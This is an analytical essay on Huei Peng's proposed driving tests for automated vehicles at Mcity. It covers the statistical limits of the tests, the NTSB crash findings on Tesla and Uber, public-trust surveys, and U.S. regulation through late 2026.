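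There is still no agreed definition of good driving. Fraade-Blanar, Favaro and their Waymo colleagues found no framework that ties the existing ideas together and proposed one called Drivership, which judges driving by what road users expect of each other. Peng took the term "roadmanship" from a RAND report on which Fraade-Blanar was the lead author.

### The 2021 demonstration

On June 17, 2021, Mcity showed parts of the test to an online audience from industry and government. Mcity (2021) lists seven scenarios: merging onto a highway, merging into a roundabout, a car cutting in, a car door opening, a deer beyond a blind curve, an unprotected left turn, and a pedestrian crossing against the signal. In one run the vehicle narrowly missed the pedestrian. Peng told the audience that "being safe is not enough," because hard braking can avoid one crash but cause trouble for the car behind.

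He recommended four further criteria: driving fast enough, obeying traffic law, not weaving, and steering and braking smoothly. The legal criterion is hard to reconcile with roadmanship. In his 2019 article, Peng had noted that people cross a double yellow line to get around a parked delivery truck, and argued that automated vehicles should copy some behavior of this kind. A vehicle that did so would look normal to other drivers but lose marks for breaking the law.

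The event showed that the team could stage these encounters on a track. Mcity's account doesn't include scores, the number of runs or a comparison between vehicles, so it isn't evidence that the test can distinguish good vehicles from bad ones. The scoring was also unfinished. A follow-on project under Peng, budgeted from September 2022, covered only cut-ins, car following and left turns, and still had to quantify the safety and other criteria. He died that November, and Mcity's project page still lists the work as in progress.

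### What a track test can miss

Peng acknowledged that no test facility could provide controlled weather for many scenarios, and he thought building one would cost too much. He suggested running the scenarios by day and night, and combining them with tests of the cameras, radars and lidars in rain and snow. But he had also argued that a vehicle's behavior depends on how its sensors, perception software and computer work together. A camera might pass its own test in the rain while the driving software mishandles the poorer images. This risk matters less for an operator that stops service in bad weather, provided the vehicle can recognize bad weather.

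The small number of repetitions is a bigger weakness. If a vehicle passes 30 random cut-ins, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that it fails fewer than about one in ten. If one failure is enough to fail the test, the result also depends on the number of cases. A vehicle that fails one case in 200 has about a 61 percent chance of passing a 100-case test and an 8 percent chance of passing a 500-case test. Peng wanted every vehicle to face the same number of cases but never specified the number, which largely determines how demanding the test is.

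For example, in later work at Michigan, Liu, Wang and colleagues put Autoware Universe, the open-source driving program, through 91 unprotected left turns in simulation, three times each (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). It crashed in 2.6 percent of the runs. A tester who did only 30 of those runs, picked at random, would have seen no crash nearly half the time.

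Nobody has yet shown that a good score predicts fewer crashes on the road either. A researcher would need to test several companies' vehicles and compare their scores with their crashes per million miles. Only Waymo has published enough mileage for such a comparison, and data from one company isn't enough to show a correlation.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who specializes in automated vehicle safety, has a more basic objection to driving tests for machines. A short driving test works for a sixteen-year-old because people that age are usually mature enough to do something reasonable when the completely unexpected happens, and the examiner can assume this without testing it. Nobody knows how to check that a machine has the same judgment. Koopman also points out that testing can reveal that software is unsafe but can't prove it safe, so he would want evidence of sound engineering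 as well.

Koopman is right that passing a test can't prove a vehicle is safe, and Mcity invited the criticism by announcing its 2021 event as a demonstration of a test concept "to prove safety." Peng's white papers describe only a minimum standard, though his random cases and corner cases test much more than a few minutes of ordinary driving would. The best reply to Koopman is that a test can be worth having even if passing it proves little, because failing it is strong evidence that a vehicle isn't ready. Henry Liu, Peng's successor at Mcity, argued in Fortune (2024) that a test would keep poor performers off the road, and acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash. The danger is that a company or a city will treat a pass as proof of safety.

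### The Mcity Safety Assessment Program

Liu reorganized the work into a two-part Mcity Safety Assessment Program, and *Safety Assessment for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Liu, 2023) places all three of Peng's parts in the first half, the Driver Licensing Test. The second half, the Driving Intelligence Test, runs a vehicle through continuous simulated traffic and uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate, which Peng's track test could not do. In November 2023, researchers began several months of testing on a May Mobility shuttle identical to those that would run in Detroit, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023).

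Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the fullest account of the program, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, in October 2026. They renamed the first half of the program the Behavioral Competency Test and thanked "the late Prof. Huei Peng" for discussions. Tinghan Wang, a lead author, had worked on Peng's last ABC project. The method still sorts cases into five levels from trivial to infeasible. For cut-ins, the boundaries around the hardest usable cases are about 0.45 g and 0.72 g, close to Peng's 0.41 g and 0.65 g. A scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative replaces his stars.

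In simulation, Autoware ran 783 cases three times each and passed six of the 14 competencies tested. It hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of runs where someone crossed outside a crosswalk. It passed the cut-in test, but Liu and colleagues found that it overreacted in 81 percent of runs, behavior of the kind Peng wanted a separate rating to reveal. In the Driving Intelligence Test, its estimated crash rate was about three per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. As in the earlier TeraSim test, the software received perfect information about its surroundings.

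The new method is meant to give 95 percent confidence in a pass, but this depends on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Peng had warned in 2019 that software may not behave so consistently, and a fault in Autoware supports his warning. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck only when another car was in a particular position relative to it. The researchers found the fault in continuous traffic and reported it to the developers, who fixed it.

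On the real track, the team tested a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a system that requires a supervising driver. It passed all ten cases, five with a left-turning car and five with a child-sized dummy crossing the road. The researchers presented this as a demonstration of the method, and ten passes are very little evidence because a system that failed one such case in five would pass ten in a row about 11 percent of the time. They needed no access to Tesla's software. Estimating a crash rate from outside is harder, since the company must either supply its software for simulation or let the tester feed virtual traffic into the car. The paper reports crash rates only for Autoware, whose code is public, so the secrecy that led Peng to leave out simulation is still an obstacle. Liu and colleagues wrote that, as of October 2026, a systematic program of third-party testing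 for automated vehicles "remains absent."

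## What he said about crashes, public trust, timelines and regulation

Peng commented on a fatal crash in 2016, before he had a test to propose. On May 7, a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white trailer against a bright sky. In an article for The Conversation, which the Electrochemical Society reprinted, Peng argued that radio communication between the two vehicles might have prevented the crash entirely.

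### Vehicle-to-vehicle radio

The technology he had in mind, dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), is similar to Wi-Fi. Each vehicle broadcasts its position, speed and direction to others ten times a second, over a range of at least 1,000 feet. Cameras and radar detect only what is in their line of sight, but a radio message can warn a car about a vehicle beyond a hill or around a blind corner. Peng cited a federal estimate that the technology could prevent or soften about 80 percent of collisions that don't involve an impaired driver. He thought the government might propose requiring it in all new cars as early as that fall.

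The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, agreed in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that radio "might have affected the outcome." But both drivers could see far enough without it to have prevented the crash. The truck driver failed to yield, and the Tesla's driver was relying too heavily on Autopilot, which Tesla had not designed to recognize a truck crossing the car's path. In 37 minutes of automated driving, the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

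A radio warning might have made the car's driver look up, or made the car brake, but only if the truck had been transmitting too. The mandate Peng expected would not have ensured that, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed it in January 2017 for new light vehicles only. NTSB called the omission of heavy trucks a missed opportunity. Even a rule for new trucks would have come too late for the truck in Florida, which was a 2014 model. NTSB also cited a simulation study in which an intersection warning system prevented 19 to 35 percent of crossing-path crashes when both vehicles had it. The 80 percent Peng quoted is a broader measure because it includes crashes that the technology would only make less severe.

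NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023, citing the emergence of a rival cellular technology and the Federal Communications Commission's changes to the rules for the radio band (Federal Register, 2023). In 2020, the commission had opened 45 MHz of the band to unlicensed devices and begun moving vehicle communication from DSRC to the cellular system. NHTSA still saw "tremendous promise" in the idea.

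Peng had lowered his expectations by then. On the panel hosted by Hitachi (2020), he said such communication would not spread quickly and suggested starting with difficult intersections, where a roadside camera or lidar could detect moving objects and broadcast their positions. This was more practical because a car with a receiver would benefit even if no other vehicle had a radio. Waymo's low injury rate, achieved without any mandate, also suggests that a driverless car can be safer than human drivers when few vehicles around it are transmitting.

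### The two deaths of March 2018

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Peng discussed the crash in January 2019, using the NTSB's preliminary report. He stressed that the test car's automatic emergency braking was off, and that the sensors had detected Herzberg six seconds before impact but the software had trouble classifying her. By his account, the system decided to brake 1.3 seconds before impact, which was too late. He added that the safety operator had been watching videos on a phone.

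The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), confirms most of this but corrects the part about braking. The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake right away, because Uber had programmed a one-second pause to prevent hard braking on false alarms and relied on the operator to step in. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the car began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before impact and was still going 39 mph when the operator took the wheel.

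Peng's track test would probably have exposed that pause. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g or applying the brakes very abruptly. Within those limits, the car needed about 16 meters to stop from 25 mph, even if it detected the hazard instantly. Suppose a pedestrian stepped out 14 meters ahead and the car had no room to steer around him. It would have waited a second, covering 11 of the 14 meters, and then hit him. Under Peng's 2020 grading, this case is hard but fair.

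A track test would not have caught the other failures that NTSB found. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown whether they were paying attention. NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to putting the operator's distraction first, arguing that 72 routine trips around the same route were bound to erode anyone's vigilance. Peng's 2019 account mentioned the operator's phone but not how Uber managed its operators.

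Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. Peng distinguished this crash from Uber's because Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which requires the driver to watch the road at all times. He criticized the name "Autopilot" for leading drivers to expect too much. He also faulted Tesla for letting the system continue when the driver's hands were off the wheel, and for not geofencing it (restricting it to a mapped area) as General Motors did with Super Cruise. Autopilot followed lane markings without using the navigation system, and Peng thought this was why the car took neither lane where the road divided and drove straight at the barrier.

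NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* supports his point about attention. It attributes the crash to Autopilot's steering and to the driver, who was probably distracted by a phone game and relied too much on the system. It lists Tesla's poor monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The statement of cause doesn't say that the product's name misled the driver. It does say, as Peng did not, that the driver's injuries were worse because the state had not repaired the cushion at the end of the barrier after an earlier crash wrecked it.

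A geofence might well have included the road where this crash happened, because it was a large divided freeway, the kind of road companies design these systems for. Peng's criticism fits the 2016 Florida crash better, because the NTSB found that the driver had used Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

### Rear-end crashes and the 94 percent figure

By 2020, Peng was also trying to explain why automated test vehicles reported more crashes per mile than human drivers, usually because another car had run into them, often while they were fully stopped. Peng gave three possible explanations:

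1. People don't report many of their own minor crashes, so the human rate looks too low.
2. The automated vehicles were not behaving normally in the eyes of other drivers.
3. Other drivers behaved less safely around them, which he called "bullying."

He concentrated on the second, abnormal driving, because it was the only one fully under the designer's control. That is a sensible reason for an engineer to work on it, but it isn't evidence that such driving caused most of the crashes.

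Peng cited human error in crashes as a reason to pursue automation. In 2016 he gave a federal estimate that 94 percent of all crashes, fatal or not, involve human error. In 2019 he applied the same percentage to the roughly 100 fatal crashes a day in the United States. The number comes from a federal survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007, in which investigators assigned each crash a "critical reason," often the last failure in the chain of events. NHTSA warned in its summary that the critical reason was not meant to be read as the cause. The survey covered crashes of differing severity, so it doesn't support a separate claim about fatal ones.

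Investigators could correctly attribute the Uber crash, one of the fatal crashes Peng discussed, to an inattentive operator, but Uber could also have prevented it by changing the software or keeping a second operator in the car. Removing human drivers would not eliminate 94 percent of crashes, because software also makes mistakes and people will still run into automated cars. Waymo's measured reduction in injury crashes is much better evidence of what automation can achieve.

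### How he thought developers could earn trust

Peng saw the 2018 deaths as a serious setback for public trust. He cited surveys in which half of respondents said they didn't trust driverless cars, and a JD Power survey in which 40 percent said they would never ride in one, whatever progress developers made. He compared these doubts to the skepticism that met the Wright brothers and wrote that trust "isn't given – it's earned over time." He wanted developers to earn it by stating clearly where and when their vehicles could operate and by putting the vehicles through comprehensive safety tests.

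The argument is better than the usual complaint that the public doesn't understand the technology, because it also applies to people who trust a system too much. At the Hitachi panel, Peng warned that drivers with good assistance systems start to think they can stop paying attention. Both Tesla drivers had relied on Autopilot to do more than it could. Stating a system's limits honestly might reassure nervous passengers and make overconfident drivers more careful.

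His comparison with aircraft supports gradual deployment, since early planes also flew only in good conditions. Airlines earned passengers' trust partly through experience and openness, but also because governments certify airliners before they carry passengers and independent investigators examine crashes. The history of aviation therefore supports compulsory testing at least as strongly as it supports the voluntary standard that Peng offered.

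### The Mcity shuttle survey

Mcity tried to measure trust directly with two driverless shuttles that ran a route of about a mile on the university's North Campus from June 2018 to December 2019, with breaks for construction. Kolodge, Cicotte and Peng (2020), in *Mcity Driverless Shuttle*, report survey responses from 318 riders and 60 nonriders who had encountered the shuttles, such as pedestrians and drivers. Among riders, 86 percent said they trusted the shuttle, 4 percent did not and 10 percent were unsure. Among nonriders, 66 percent trusted it. Mcity (2020) gives the nonriders' figure as 66 percent in one place and 67 percent in another.

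Peng said in Mcity's announcement that the results showed the importance of "robust preparation and oversight." The study can't establish that because it didn't compare the shuttle with one run less carefully. It is also weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Most respondents were students, faculty and staff, and people chose whether to ride and whether to answer. The rider responses amount to roughly 5 percent of the about 6,000 passengers. Curiosity and an interest in automated vehicles were the main reasons for riding, and 86 percent of respondents rode only once. Mcity also invited people to respond again if their experience changed, so some may have answered more than once.

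The shuttles averaged 10 mph and always had a safety conductor on board. Kolodge and colleagues found that the low speed made riders feel safer and that riders appreciated having the conductor as a backup. The conductors also regularly stopped the shuttle manually at crosswalks, because the software would have stopped more abruptly and closer to pedestrians. Riders were therefore rating a mixture of automated and human driving, and their trust in it is weak evidence of whether they would ride at 45 mph in a car with no conductor.

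In the survey, 64 percent of riders said the experience had made them more interested in self-driving vehicles, and 3 percent said it had made them less interested. Among nonriders, 58 percent said they were more interested and 13 percent said less. This is reasonable evidence that a pleasant ride increases interest among people who are already curious, but the researchers did not measure trust before the ride, so they can't say how much trust rose.

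National surveys are much less encouraging. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) covers an April 2026 survey of 2,898 American vehicle owners. Its confidence index was 39 out of 100, the same as in 2024 and only two points higher than in 2023. Fewer than one in four respondents were comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. From 2024 to 2026, the share who correctly identified full automation rose from 43 to 58 percent.

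So people learned more about the technology without becoming more confident in it, which suggests that clear explanations alone may not be enough. Peng also wanted independent tests, which the United States has not tried on a large scale, so the 2026 survey doesn't show whether his full plan would work.

### Timelines

Peng avoided naming a year for driverless cars. *Mcity Expert Weighs In On Autonomous Driving*, the investment firm Deepwater's account of a visit to Mcity, apparently in 2017, quotes him as saying that a car that is "90% safe is relatively easy," that 99 percent is harder and that the last 1 percent would take a very long time. He meant that early progress is a poor guide to how long the remaining work will take. He did not define the percentages, but they can't be ordinary crash rates, since a car that crashed on 1 percent of its trips would be extremely dangerous.

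In 2019, Peng expected automated vehicles to remain at Level 4, with limited deployment, for "the next few decades," and called Level 5 a long-term opportunity. In 2020 he added that Level 4 would start in shared, professionally managed fleets, because the sensors and computers were too expensive for a car that someone drives two hours a day. A fleet vehicle might run for 12 hours a day. Equipment that cost $50,000 and lasted five years would add about $14 to each hour of driving in the private car and about $2.30 in the fleet vehicle.

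He was right about the form the service would take. Waymo still runs a Level 4 service, with a managed fleet within defined areas, although Fortune reported in November 2026 that it was giving more than half a million rides a week. Axios' *Waymo's Detroit rollout raises oversight questions* describes the company testing in Peng's home state with a specialist at the wheel and planning to go driverless later in 2026.

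Waymo's operational design domain (ODD) has shrunk as well as grown. Fortune reported that on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued to operate on city streets. The scenarios that Mcity's members cut from the track test include obeying a police officer who is directing traffic.

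The freeway suspension fits Peng's expectation of limited service, though almost anything short of Level 5 would fit it too. He never said how many cities or rides would count as more than limited. It is also too early to judge his prediction of "decades", which he made less than eight years ago.

### His positions on regulation

In 2017, the Department of Transportation announced new voluntary guidance for automated vehicles at Mcity's test track. The University of Michigan's *Federal automated vehicle guidance* includes a joint statement by Peng and Jim Sayer, who directed the university's transportation research institute. They called the guidance "an important step forward" that would help speed up development and testing, and did not ask for a compulsory test.

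After the 2018 deaths, Peng took a firmer position. NHTSA had asked for comments on a possible pilot program for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles and mentioned future performance standards. Peng understood this to mean that vehicles would have to pass a minimum safety test before joining, much as people must pass a driving test. In a January 2019 white paper, he called that "an excellent idea," but he also presented his own test as a possible "voluntary standard."

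The white paper is still better evidence of his view than the Metromode reporter's paraphrase that the lack of a federal mandate was "just fine with Peng."

In April 2020, Peng complained that developers could test on public roads in many states "with little oversight." Few companies had submitted the voluntary safety reports that NHTSA requested, and nobody required an independent safety check before road testing. He called such a check crucial for public trust and noted that NTSB had asked for tighter federal oversight after the Uber investigation. But NTSB recommended something different from Peng's check. It wanted NHTSA to require and evaluate companies' own safety assessments, including their plans for keeping operators attentive. That would have addressed the management failures at Uber that a track test would miss.

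Peng consistently wanted vehicles to pass a test before they reached the public, but he was unclear about who should make companies take it. The company with the worst vehicle has the most reason to skip a voluntary test. He may have seen a voluntary standard as a first step toward a compulsory one, but he doesn't say so in his white papers. He also addressed different stages of development. His 2019 proposal concerned entry to a federal pilot program, while his 2020 complaint covered all road testing, including prototypes with an operator on board. A reasonable pass mark for a driverless taxi could be too strict for a supervised prototype.

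Henry Liu, Peng's successor, was clearer about the government's role. Krisher (2024) reports in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* that Liu called for a national test that vehicles must pass before they travel on public roads. Liu said it should cover unprotected left turns, stop signs and yielding to a small pedestrian, and that a company ready for large-scale deployment should find it easy. But he allowed that the test might be voluntary. In June 2025, Liu and Greg McGuire, Mcity's managing director, urged federal policymakers to write safety testing guidelines (Mcity, 2025).

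### What the law requires in late 2026

Federal law still doesn't require a driverless car to pass a driving test. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards for all cars, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterward. Liu told Krisher that Europe and China already used third-party tests. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary federal review program for automated vehicles, but withdrew it in 2026.

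The government has meanwhile been removing rules written for human drivers. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* covers a proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, and Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels. Neither change would affect how hard it is to show that the software drives well. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes a plan closer to Peng's concerns, reporting that in July 2026 the administration was developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. If companies certify their own compliance with those requirements too, no outside body will check that the vehicles meet them before deployment.

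Michigan requires little more. Under laws it passed in 2016, a manufacturer that wants to run a driverless taxi network certifies that its own vehicles can obey traffic law, and the vehicles don't need to pass a state driving test. Axios reports that no single body is in charge of how the vehicles fit into city streets, and quotes Liu asking who would move a stopped car and with what equipment, which a track test wouldn't settle either.

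California is stricter. A company needs a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles. To get one, it must define the vehicle's ODD and certify that it has tested the vehicle under those conditions. It needs separate permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The state can also restrict a service later, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving. California makes companies state their vehicles' limits, as Peng wanted, but relies on the companies' own testing to show that the vehicles can drive safely within them.
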